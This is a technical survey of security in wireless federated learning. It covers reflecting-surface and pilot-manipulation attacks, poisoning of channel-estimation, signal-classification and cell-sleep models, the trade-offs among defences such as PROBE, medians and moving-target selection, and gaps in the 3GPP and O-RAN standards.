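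*Nonreciprocal RIS-Aided Covert Channel Reciprocity Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes how an attacker can use a reconfigurable intelligent surface (RIS) to make the uplink and downlink channels differ. In an older version of the attack, the surface reflects one way while phones send their pilots and another way while the base station transmits. The base station then shapes its beams for a channel that has changed, so signals meant for different phones interfere with each other. The surface needs no knowledge of the channels, but it has to keep changing its settings, which a network can notice. A newer design always reflects uplink and downlink signals differently, so it needs neither rapid switching nor timing information.

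AirComp depends on the same assumption, because each client uses its measurement of the channel from the server to transmit back to the server. A surface that made the two directions differ would give each client a different error, so the clients' updates would reach the server with the wrong weights and phases. No published experiment seems to have tested this attack on federated learning, so the size of the effect is unknown.

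Defending against a hostile surface is difficult because the network doesn't know where the surface is or how its owner has configured it. According to *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025), a published defence against pilot corruption needs specially designed pilots and extra transmissions. A defence against surface-based jamming is limited by how accurately the network can estimate the channel through the surface.

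The operator's own surfaces are another weak point. *MALRIS* (2025) models a surface that behaves normally for half of the session, then diverts part of the signal to an eavesdropper. This matters little for encrypted updates, but AirComp signals are not encrypted.

### A server that understates the channel

Receiver noise hides some of what clients send, and several AirComp schemes count it towards the clients' differential privacy. For this, clients must know how strongly their signals will reach the server, which they estimate from the server's pilots. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2020), in *Private Wireless Federated Learning with Anonymous Over-the-Air Computation*, point out that a curious server can exploit this dependence by making the channel look worse than it is. If the server weakens a pilot common to all clients, each client's estimate becomes $\alpha$ times the true value, with $\alpha$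 between 0 and 1.

The standard formula for privacy from Gaussian noise shows the effect:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest change that altering the protected data can make to the received signal, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the square root is about 4.84.

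Suppose the clients add no noise of their own and the receiver's noise is 12.1 times $\Delta$, which gives $\epsilon = 0.4$ per round. A client with a true channel of 0.8 should multiply its signal by 1.25 so that it arrives at strength 1. If the server sends its pilot at half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$), the client estimates its channel as 0.4 and multiplies its signal by 2.5, so the signal arrives at strength 2. This doubles $\Delta$ while the receiver's noise stays the same, so $\epsilon$ rises to 0.8. The data can then change the probability of any result by a factor of roughly 2.2, up from 1.5. The formula holds only for $\epsilon$ below 1, so a much smaller $\alpha$ would need a different calculation.

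Clients that add some noise of their own are vulnerable in another way. If they expect their signals to arrive weakly, they calculate that the receiver's noise will provide most of the protection, so they add less of their own.

The client can't easily notice the attack, because a weakened pilot looks the same as one that has travelled a long distance. On an ordinary call, the same attack would make the phone transmit at higher power than necessary, which wastes battery and interferes with its neighbours but doesn't reveal anything in the call. The clients' power limits the attack, since $\alpha = 0.5$ requires four times the power and $\alpha = 0.1$ requires a hundred times.

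Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz have the clients ignore the receiver's noise and add all the noise the privacy limit requires, in equal shares. Each client sends its noise together with its update, so a false pilot amplifies both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the receiver's noise, so it holds even if the server reduces that noise. As with shared noise in secure aggregation, the protection weakens gradually if some clients fail to transmit.

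This reduces accuracy, because the clients add noise that the receiver would partly have supplied. The scheme also relies on each round using only a small random share of the data. In a numerical example, the total $\epsilon$ exceeded 100 when rounds used half or all of the data, which gives hardly any privacy.

### How PROBE limits the attack

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Private Over-the-Air Federated Learning at Band-Limited Edge*, object that this remedy ignores the clients' power limits. A client whose estimate is far too low may need more power than it has. Their protocol, PROBE, ties the transmit level to what the weakest client can deliver:

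1. From the pilot, each client works out how strongly its signal could arrive at full power, and reports that figure to the server.
2. The server announces a common level no higher than the lowest report. Each client checks that the level doesn't exceed its own figure.
3. In each round, the server names a random subset of the model's parameters. Each client takes those parts of its gradient, adds noise, and scales the noisy result to arrive at the common level.

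Suppose two clients' signals could arrive at strengths of up to 1 and 4. With an honest pilot, the common level is 1 and both signals arrive at 1. If the server halves the pilot, the clients report 0.5 and 2, and the common level becomes 0.5. The weaker client uses full power to reach what it calculates as 0.5, but its signal actually arrives at 1, as does the stronger client's. If the server announces a level of 1 anyway, the weaker client detects that something is wrong because 1 exceeds its own figure of 0.5.

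The false pilot therefore drops out of the privacy bound for a round:

$$\epsilon_t \le \frac{2L\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{m}{\rho}\,\sigma^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_0^2}{\hat\kappa}\left(L^2 + d\,\sigma^2\right)}}$$

Each of the $m$ clients adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\sigma_0$ is the receiver's own noise. $L$ is the upper limit on the size of a gradient, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\rho$ is the share of them that clients send. $\hat\kappa$ is an upper limit on how strongly any client's signal could arrive. The receiver's noise counts only as much as it would if a signal arrived at that limit, so the clients can add less noise than if they ignored the receiver's noise.

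One weak client makes the whole sum noisier, as in ordinary AirComp, and a longer run needs more noise in each round, as in Feng and colleagues' scheme. Sending fewer parameters improves privacy and saves bandwidth but slows learning. In Tao and colleagues' analysis of general neural-network losses, halving the share of parameters sent doubles the number of rounds needed.

The experiments used values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 with 5 to 20 clients training an image network, and the final training loss hardly changed. This shows that the false pilot doesn't harm learning, but a curious server would try to extract data, which the experiments didn't attempt. The evidence for privacy is therefore the theorem. The simulation also gave every client the same channel. On small colour photographs, the loss was still above about 1.25 after 50 rounds in all these runs. Guessing among ten classes gives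 2.3, so the models were weak even without an attack.

PROBE's guarantee assumes that the server can only scale every client's estimate by the same factor. A base station with many antennas might be able to send one client a weaker pilot than the others. If that client had enough power to compensate and its signal arrived with ten times the amplitude of each of 19 others, the other clients' noise would do little to hide it. Ignoring receiver noise, the client's $\epsilon$ would be about four times the planned value.

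### Channel models trained on false reports

Planned networks may use machine learning to estimate channels, and federated learning would let base stations train such a model together. The training data would come from received radio signals and measurements reported by phones, so an attacker could corrupt the model by falsifying either, without joining the training.

Fang, Han and Schotten (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning for Wireless Networks*, simulated ten small base stations that serve 1,000 phones. Each station collects about 200 examples of pilots and the matching CSI from nearby phones, trains a small convolutional network on them, and sends the new parameters to a larger base station for averaging. The stations and their links are secure. The attacker either controls some of the phones or sits between the phones and a station, and supplies false CSI in one of three ways:

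- **Replayed.** The CSI is genuine but old.
- **Identical.** Every false report contains the same values.
- **Reversed.** Each value moves to the opposite side of the average, so with an average of 3, a value of 5 becomes 1.

Reversed reports did the most reliable damage. When the model sees similar pilots with both true and reversed CSI, its best fit is a compromise between the two. If a share $r$ of the reports is reversed, the model learns only a fraction $1-2r$ of the true variation around the average. At 20% it learns 60% of the variation, and at 50% it learns none and always predicts the average. A man-in-the-middle attacker has to know the true CSI precisely to reverse it, but a phone can reverse its own.

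Replayed reports had little effect because old CSI resembles current CSI. The effect of identical reports depended on how varied the genuine data were. They hurt the federated model more than a model trained centrally on all the data, because each station had only a small, fairly uniform dataset.

Concentrating the attack on one station made it stronger, because the attackers' phones add examples, which give the station more weight in the average. If ten stations hold 200 examples each and attackers raise one station's total to 600, its weight rises from 10% to 25%. When attackers made up 30% in this test, the model fitted the reversed reports as well as the genuine ones, so its errors could no longer be used to identify the false ones. With identical reports, this happened at 50%.

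Taking the median of the stations' parameters stops an attack on one station but slows learning. Fang and colleagues propose a variant that uses only the parameters close to the median. When 20% of the reports were reversed, it resisted the attack as well as the plain median, and without an attack it learned much faster.

When the attackers spread over all the stations, no way of combining the models helped, because every station's data were partly false. Fang and colleagues mention that attackers could use drones to reach that many stations. In the defense for this case, each station runs the current shared model on its new examples and replaces any that produce unusually large errors with copies of trusted examples. Under all three attacks, the resulting model came close to one trained only on genuine data.

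The stations keep retraining because high-frequency channels change with the weather. An example from the first heavy rain also produces a large error, so the filter may throw out the data that the model most needs. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can discard new features, and their simulation didn't include stations with very different data.

Reflecting surfaces, as well as phones, can be a source of false measurements. *Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (2026) considers a roadside unit that measures vehicles' speeds from their radio echoes. A hostile surface reflects the signal with a steadily changing phase, which looks like motion, and the unit records a false speed if the false echo is at least as strong as the real one. The false echo's power grows with about the square of the number of reflecting elements.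 If a federated model trained on such measurements, the surface could falsify its training data.

No 2026 study seems to have tested a poisoned federated channel model. The work on injected pilots is close, but the model it attacks isn't federated.

### Signal classifiers

Networks can also use models that recognise types of radio signal, which helps devices share spectrum. Wang, Sahay and Brinton (2023), in *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?*, trained such a model on a public set of recorded signals with ten modulation types (ways of encoding data in a radio wave), divided among ten devices. From training round 25, some devices added a disturbance to their own training signals, computed from the current model to make it misclassify them, but left the labels correct. The table shows roughly how many percentage points of accuracy the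 shared model lost.

| Attack | Evenly spread data | Three signal types per device |
|---|---|---|
| Computed disturbance, 3 of 10 devices | 31 | 17 |
| Random noise of equal power, 3 of 10 devices | 14 | 13 |
| Wrong labels, 3 of 10 devices | 5 | 4 |
| Computed disturbance, 1 of 10 devices | 11 | 5 |

The damage grew in proportion to the share of malicious devices. Four malicious devices caused a loss of about 30 points in a group of ten and about 10 points in a group of 25. When each device had only a few signal types, the attackers could damage only the types they held.

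The signals have ten times the power of the background noise. In the stronger setting, the disturbance has about 6.5 times the noise's power, or about 65% of the signal's. Wang and colleagues call the disturbance imperceptible because it looks like ordinary radio noise, but if the server collected a few samples, they would be far noisier than those from other devices.

These attackers are clients that alter their own recordings. An outsider could try to transmit a similar disturbance while honest devices are recording, but it would need to know the current model and the channel to each device, and to time the transmission well. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

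*Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers* (Wang, Sahay and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, describes a defence that gives the server 500 clean signals from eight of the ten types. The server tests every device's model on these signals and excludes from the average any model whose accuracy is too far below that of the previous shared model. The allowed drop is between 30 and 40 points, depending on how much the models' raw outputs differ from each other.

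When three of ten devices used a stronger version of the attack, the defended model finished within one point of an unattacked model on evenly spread data and within four points on uneven data. The other defences wrongly rejected many more honest devices, as the table shows, even though those that needed to know the number of attackers were given it.

| Defence | Honest devices wrongly rejected, even data | Uneven data |
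|---|---|---|
| Median | 34.4% | 33.9% |
| Average without extreme values | 38.4% | 37.9% |
| Median after a check on clean signals | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Average without extremes, after the same check | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' threshold | 0% | 0.3% |

When the attack was weak and the data uneven, the median and the trimmed average did slightly worse than no defence, so discarding an honest device with unusual signals can do more harm than keeping a mildly malicious one.

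The wide allowance that protects honest devices also protects a careful attacker. If the shared model is 74% accurate, a device stays in the training as long as its own model scores above about 44%, so an attacker who stayed just above that threshold could take part in every round.

### Cell sleep

A poisoned model that makes decisions for a network can harm the network directly. In *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulated one large base station and 20 small ones that can sleep to save energy. Each small station trains a model by reinforcement learning, trying actions and learning from a score that rises with data throughput and falls with lost packets and energy use. The model chooses between full operation, a sleep mode that uses half the energy and a deep sleep that uses 15%.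 The large station averages the 20 models with equal weight.

The attacker controls the sleep application at three of the 20 stations.

| What the three stations send | Change in throughput | Change in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained with about 5% of records falsified (good scores turned into bad ones) | −10.2% | −3.9% |
| Artificially generated parameters that resemble honest ones | −36.5% | −28.7% |
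| Models trained to prefer the worst action while staying close to the shared model | −69.3% | −79.5% |

The last attack slows the network and reduces its energy efficiency (data delivered per unit of energy), because base stations are in sleep mode when phones need them.

Krum, a similarity check, did little against the generated parameters and restored at most 74.6% of normal throughput against the last attack. Both attacks are designed to produce models that resemble honest ones, and the stations' models already differ because their traffic differs.

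The best defence works at the stations instead of the server. Each station keeps a private model alongside a copy of the shared one and compares their choices on its own data. If the choices differ too much, the station stops learning from the shared model. Under the last attack, this defence restored at least 94% of normal energy efficiency and almost all of the throughput. When Zhang and colleagues switched it on partway through an attack, the network recovered.

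They also derive an upper limit on how often any attack can make an honest station choose a wrong action. The proof assumes that each station's own data are enough to learn the best action, but a station with such data would have little need for federated learning. The simulated recovery is therefore better evidence for the defence than the proof is.

### From a poisoned model to a worse network and back

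These results suggest a loop in which a poisoned model degrades the network, the degraded network loses some of the next round's updates, and the model gets worse still. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026) argues that wrong predictions by attacked 6G models could lead to badly allocated resources, poorer service or even large-scale disruption, but it doesn't discuss how these consequences would affect later training.

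| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| False measurements from outside corrupt a federated model | Simulated for channel estimation |
| A corrupted model slows the network | Simulated for cell sleep, with compromised stations |
| The slower network delays or loses later updates | Argued only |
| Missing updates distort the model | Simulated and tested with jammed or dropped updates, not with a network that a model had degraded |
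| The distorted model slows the network further | Argued only |

No single experiment has connected the first two steps either. Fang and colleagues measured errors in the channel estimates but not how those errors affected phones' data rates. In the cell-sleep study, attackers taking part in the training caused the throughput losses.

The third step is plausible for phones that send model updates wirelessly. If uplink speed fell by 69.3%, a 4 MB update that normally takes 3.2 seconds would take 10.4 seconds and miss a five-second server deadline. But Zhang and colleagues measured downlink throughput, and their simulation didn't send the models over the slowed network. Their clients are base stations, which could exchange models by cable, in which case the loop would stop at this step.

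Even when updates are summed over the air, a slower network wouldn't necessarily make the poisoning worse. If every client's updates are equally likely to miss the deadline, the attackers lose theirs too, and their average share of the sum stays the same. Training slows down, but the loop would strengthen the attack only if honest updates missed the deadline more often than false ones, for example because the model switched off the stations that serve honest clients while the attackers kept a good connection.

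*Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (2025) describes another feedback loop, which runs through the training data and needs no change in network speed. Some planned systems use generative models at the edge of the network to produce extra training examples. If an attacker corrupts the generator, the generator feeds false examples into federated learning, and the corrupted federated model then degrades the next version of the generator. The paper argues that the corruption in each model would worsen the other, but doesn't test this.

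## Where the defences conflict and what the standards leave open

No single defence covers all of these attacks, so a server would have to combine several, and some defences interfere with each other. For example, measures that keep training going over a bad link can hide an attack on that link, and those that keep updates private can hide false updates.

### Tolerating missing updates

A jammer can stall a server that waits for every client, as in the FLINT tests. A server that closes each round at a deadline avoids the delay, but a jammed client then looks like a phone that lost its signal.

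The server can look for clients that fail suspiciously often, but this takes longer the more failures it accepts as normal. If honest clients fail 20% of the time, five failures in a row are enough to make a client stand out, but if they fail half the time, the server needs twelve in a row for the same confidence. With 60 clients and ten places per round, each client is selected about every six rounds, so detection takes about 30 rounds at the lower failure rate and 72 at the higher one.

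Severi and colleagues' defence works without detection by increasing the chances that clients holding a threatened class are chosen, but this reduces the other clients' influence. In the example with 15 clients holding the class, the other 45 would normally fill 7.5 of the ten places. When the server doubles the chances of the 15, the other 45 fill only five places, so they lose a third of their influence on the model.

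### Checking updates that the server can't read

Medians, clipping and similarity checks need the individual updates, which secure aggregation and AirComp hide. A masked update that is a thousand times too large looks as random as an honest one, so the server can't reject it before adding it to the others. *A Survey On Security and Privacy Aspects and Solutions for Federated Learning*, by Erdal, Karakoç and Özdemir, identifies achieving security and privacy together as the principal challenge and finds that published solutions often have practical limits.

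One compromise is to run secure aggregation within small groups and take the median of the group averages, as some AirComp schemes do. With 100 clients in ten groups, this median tolerates up to four attackers, whereas a median of 100 separate updates would tolerate 49. Each update is also summed with only nine others instead of 99, which raises Zhu and colleagues' bound on what the sum reveals about one client by a factor of about eleven.

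Clients can also prove that their hidden updates obey a rule. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client can prove, for example, that the length of its update is below a limit. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, a digit recogniser reached the same accuracy as one trained without attackers, at 2.4 seconds per round. The clients have to check each other's proofs, which adds messages that a phone on a weak link can miss. The rule must also apply to one update at a time, so this method can't compute a median across clients. A harmful update that stays under the limit still passes.

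Proofs don't carry over to AirComp, because a client could send one over a separate digital link and then transmit different values over the air or use the wrong power.

### Privacy noise as cover

Noise added for differential privacy makes updates hard to check even when the server can read them. Suppose a model has one million parameters and each client clips its update to a length of 1. A hundred clients share the noise, so each adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every parameter. The noise in one client's update then has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 100$, a hundred times the length of the update itself.

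A server can measure how similar two updates are by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding up the products. Without noise, two identical updates of length 1 give 1, and an update and its reverse give −1. Suppose each update has 1,000,000 parameters, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The noise then adds a random term with a typical size of $0.1 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$, so the server can't tell an honest update from a reversed one by comparing it with the others.

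A server with its own clean data, as in FedSAC, can compare each client's update with a noiseless one. The random term is then only about 0.1, so the server can detect a reversed update. But the clients can add so little noise only because secure aggregation hides each update in the sum. If the server reads the updates individually, each client has to add all the noise itself, with a standard deviation of 1. The random term is then as large as the signal, and the check fails again.

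The server could instead inspect the updates, then clip them and add the noise itself. This works, but the clients then have to trust the server with the information that the noise and the masks were meant to hide from it.

### Judging devices by their traffic

A defence that doesn't look at updates could work alongside masks and noise. In *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack*, Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that an attacker must send a device traffic before taking it over. A *moving target defence* keeps changing a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Their version changes which devices take part in each round.

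A small recurrent network uses the log of security events on each device to predict the probability that the device's next update will be poisoned. The system must exclude any device whose probability is 75% or higher. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, selects participants from the remaining devices. Its reward rises as the loss and the time per round fall.

Kianpisheh and colleagues simulated ten vehicles training a detector for network flooding attacks as they drove around a street grid with two base stations. In each run, the attacker took over two to four devices. In the first attack, these devices pulled the model towards a target ten times as large as the shared model and opposite in sign. In the second, they shifted each parameter by a fraction of the honest devices' spread, which made the false updates hard to spot.

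| Situation | Accuracy in the last round or at best |
|---|---|
| No attack | 92% |
| First attack, no defence | 5% |
| First attack, two random devices excluded per round | 57% |
| First attack, moving target defence | 88% |
| Second attack, moving target defence | 86% |

The defence excluded 92–96% of the malicious updates in the first attack and 87–94% in the second. However, the first attack is crude. It reduced accuracy on a yes-or-no question to 5%, much worse than guessing, which a server with a few test examples would notice at once. The second attack hardly lowered accuracy even without a defence, so the 86% accuracy with the defence suggests that here the defence lowered accuracy more than the attack did.

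Kianpisheh and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy mainly to false alarms. Their chosen predictor missed 27% of attacks and wrongly flagged 24% of harmless traffic. With three compromised devices out of ten, a detector with those error rates would on average flag 2.2 of the three and 1.7 of the seven honest ones. With ten compromised devices out of 10,000, it would flag about seven of them and 2,400 honest ones. Another version missed 88% of the attacks but had a higher accuracy, also 88%, because most of the traffic was harmless.

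The method also depends on how the attacker controls the device. The simulated attacker used a botnet, whose control traffic leaves a pattern in the logs. An attacker who poisons the model from their own phone doesn't need to send the phone any suspicious traffic.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

This defence can exclude vehicles that aren't suspicious, because its reward also favours short rounds. Kianpisheh and colleagues note that leaving out a device with a slow processor or a poor connection saves time. The reward therefore favours dropping a harmless device at the edge of coverage, which also removes its owner's data from training.

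Unusual data cause the same confusion when a server inspects updates. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* points out that uneven data weaken robust aggregation and help attackers hide a false update among honest ones that already differ. Sifaou and Li's resampling and Wang and colleagues' wide threshold both protected honest clients with unusual data, but they also made attacks easier.

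A server could reduce the problem by collecting more information about each client, such as its usual signal strength or the kind of data it holds, but federated learning is designed partly to avoid this.

### The 2023 research programme

In 2023, *Challenges and Opportunities for Beyond-5G Wireless Security* described most security research as an arms race in which researchers find an attack and then look for a remedy. It proposed instead calculating how much data a link can deliver whatever an attacker does within a stated limit. In the simplest case, the attacker may flip or erase up to a fixed share of the bits, and theorists have solved this case for several assumptions about what the attacker knows. For other radio channels, an attacker who is unsure of the channel can often do no better than send noise, but the survey cautions that this doesn't hold in general.

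The theory of eavesdropping is further along, but it fits federated learning poorly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, report that the theoretical limits are fairly well understood for one sender, one receiver and one eavesdropper. For several senders, as when clients upload together, researchers know the exact limits only in a few special cases.

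Liu and colleagues describe an established limit on hiding uploads through covert communication, the *square root law*. If the listener knows the channel perfectly, the number of bits a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the number of channel uses. If the number of hidden bits equalled that square root (an illustrative assumption), a 4 MB update, which has 32 million bits, would need about $10^{15}$ uses, or 32 years at a million uses per second. A friendly jammer gets around the law only if the listener is unsure how strong the jamming is.

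Some results on federated learning hold against every attacker of a stated kind. Examples are Sifaou and Li's guarantee for grouped medians and Tao and colleagues' privacy bound for PROBE. Each covers one step of the process under its own assumptions. There seems to be no theorem yet for a whole training run in which an attacker with a fixed budget may listen, jam and poison.

The survey also called for new ways to measure channels, models of attackers with limited power and knowledge, experiments to confirm those models, and pilots designed around them. The work on injected pilots and on surfaces that treat uplink and downlink differently has mostly found more attacks, although PROBE removes one weakness.

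Researchers have done the most work on the survey's third proposal, to combine machine-learning attacks with realistic models of the radio link. Wang and colleagues poisoned signal recordings, Barkatsa and colleagues studied devices that jam and poison at once, and Shuvo and colleagues used fingerprinting before jamming. The survey also predicted that coding and compression would add protection, but the evidence for this is weak so far. FLINT still identified most of the compressed and padded updates, and compact adapter updates still exposed small images.

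### What 3GPP specifies

3GPP has specified federated learning since Release 18 of its standards, but the clients are parts of the network. They are network data analytics functions (NWDAFs), which collect data about the network and make predictions from them. Under 3GPP's *Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs*, NWDAFs in different areas keep their input data and share only models and training results. They usually communicate over the operator's own network, so a jammer next to a phone can't disrupt these updates.

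The security work deals mainly with who may take part and who may obtain a model. 3GPP's *TR 33.738* (2023) has six key issues, including how to authorise the NWDAFs that join a federated learning group and how to protect stored and shared models. Another concerns detecting network functions that behave abnormally, which might catch a compromised participant. None of the six has poisoning or the privacy of individual updates in its title. Authorisation keeps outsiders from joining, but an attacker who controls an authorised participant can still send false updates.

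An annex to TS 33.501, the main security specification, now has rules for storing and sharing models, and 3GPP draft text applies them to models that locate phones. The rules came from work on *horizontal* federated learning, in which participants hold the same kind of records about different people. In *vertical* federated learning, participants hold different information about the same people, as an operator and an app company might. According to a later 3GPP draft, 3GPP did not study the security of the vertical form in Release 18, including cases where the participants belong to different organisations.

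3GPP's *TR 33.877* (2022), a draft study of machine learning in the radio network, lists robustness against data poisoning as one of two key issues, but its solutions section contains only an empty template.

Work on 6G security is at an early stage. The February 2026 draft of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) lists seven areas, from the overall architecture to data collection for security monitoring, none of which is about AI. One of its goals is to avoid multiple options for the same function. If 3GPP achieves this, operators might have fewer chances to leave protections such as integrity checks switched off.

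Most radio attacks on training use the lowest layers of the radio link, and the draft leaves the security of those layers for further study. It does open a key issue on MAC control elements, short control messages that carry, among other things, reports of how much data a phone has waiting and corrections to its timing. Protecting them would matter if 6G adopted AirComp, which depends on close timing. It wouldn't hide the scheduling messages that FLINT reads, because those travel on a separate physical channel.

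At that month's meeting, Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and eleven other organisations proposed a separate area for AI in 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026). The proposal would follow whatever AI functions the 6G architecture adopts, and it doesn't yet name any key issues. An earlier company proposal to 3GPP would have covered AI but treated the design and security of the algorithms as "out of 3GPP scope". Neither proposal has been agreed. If the earlier proposal's approach prevails, whoever builds the system will still have to choose between a plain average and a median, and deal with the conflicts with privacy.

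Companies also reached no consensus on user consent for collecting data from phones to train models on the network side, according to the agenda of the February meeting (3GPP, 2026).

### What the O-RAN ALLIANCE requires

The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which writes specifications for base stations built from different suppliers' parts, has gone further on machine learning. Networks built to its specifications run third-party applications that use machine learning to control the radio. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (Liang and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry forecast of about 1.3 million Open RAN base stations by the end of the decade.

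The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) added 39 threats from AI and machine learning to its threat model in 2024, after a review that covered data poisoning, model poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. New security requirements followed. A year later, the alliance's mandatory requirements included protecting models against alteration, preventing data poisoning, using differential privacy, splitting models, retraining them, and disguising their energy use and response time (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026).

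The list of requirements does not mention federated learning or secure aggregation. It includes both differential privacy and poisoning prevention without noting that the noise added for privacy can hide a poisoned update. A supplier that trains a model in one place could meet both requirements by inspecting the data before adding noise. In federated learning, the noise is often meant to hide the update from the same party that wants to inspect it.

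Extra protection for control and timing traffic is also optional on the link between a base station's antenna unit and its processing unit. User data stay protected there because 5G has already encrypted them, but an AirComp sum would cross the link without that encryption, so only the optional layer would protect it.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's non-binding research report *Data Privacy Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (2025) presents federated learning as one of five ways to protect privacy. The others are homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data), differential privacy, multi-party computation and a common format for anonymised data. The report also describes the trustworthiness of training data and models as a critical concern.

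### How realistic the attackers are

Most poisoning experiments give the attacker a large share of the clients, such as 15% in Yao and colleagues' simulation and up to 40% in Kianpisheh and colleagues'. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (*Back to the Drawing Board*, 2022) argue that nobody could control such a share of a deployed system with millions of phones. They estimate a realistic share at 0.1% or less, and found that simple defences, such as limiting the norm of each update, kept the model accurate against so few attackers.

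In Google's older keyboard training, 0.1% of the 8.5 million contributing phones would be 8,500, which is already a sizeable botnet. A round of 6,500 phones would include six or seven of them on average.

The argument covers attacks meant to make the model worse in general. An attacker who wants the model to fail on one rare kind of input may need fewer clients, because few honest clients hold the data that would correct the error.

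In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) accept that compromising a large share of real phones is unrealistic, but argue that an attacker can enrol fake clients instead. Their fake clients all pull the model towards a low-accuracy one, and this did significant damage even when the server limited the length of updates. An attacker can create fake clients easily if the system accepts any copy of an app, but needs a subscription for each one if the system ties clients to SIM cards, as Zhang and colleagues' single-message protocol does.

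An attacker on the radio link doesn't need to control any client, real or fake. The 2023 survey notes that inexpensive software-defined radios and public standards make it increasingly feasible for outsiders to inject signals. Every sensor in Shi and Sagduyu's jamming experiment was honest, so limits on the number of compromised clients don't restrict this attacker.

Distance makes this kind of blocking harder, however. To block the same share of clients as Severi and colleagues' attacker, a jammer would have to reach about 540 of the 6,500 phones in a round. Those phones would be scattered across a country and would change every round, so the attacker would need a large network of jammers or control of equipment that carries many phones' traffic.

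For training on millions of phones, the sceptics seem right about general damage, whether the attacker poisons updates or jams them. A factory with a dozen machines is more vulnerable because one compromised machine is 8% of the clients, a single jammer may cover the whole site, and the same machines take part repeatedly, which gives an attacker time to learn which ones matter. Most of the simulations are closer in size to the factory, although the results are often presented as a threat to federated learning in general.

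Apart from the Wi-Fi and 5G tests by Shuvo and colleagues, nearly all the evidence on attacking training over the radio link comes from simulations. There seems to be no public report of an attack on federated learning over a commercial mobile network, but so little training runs over such networks that there has been almost nothing to attack.
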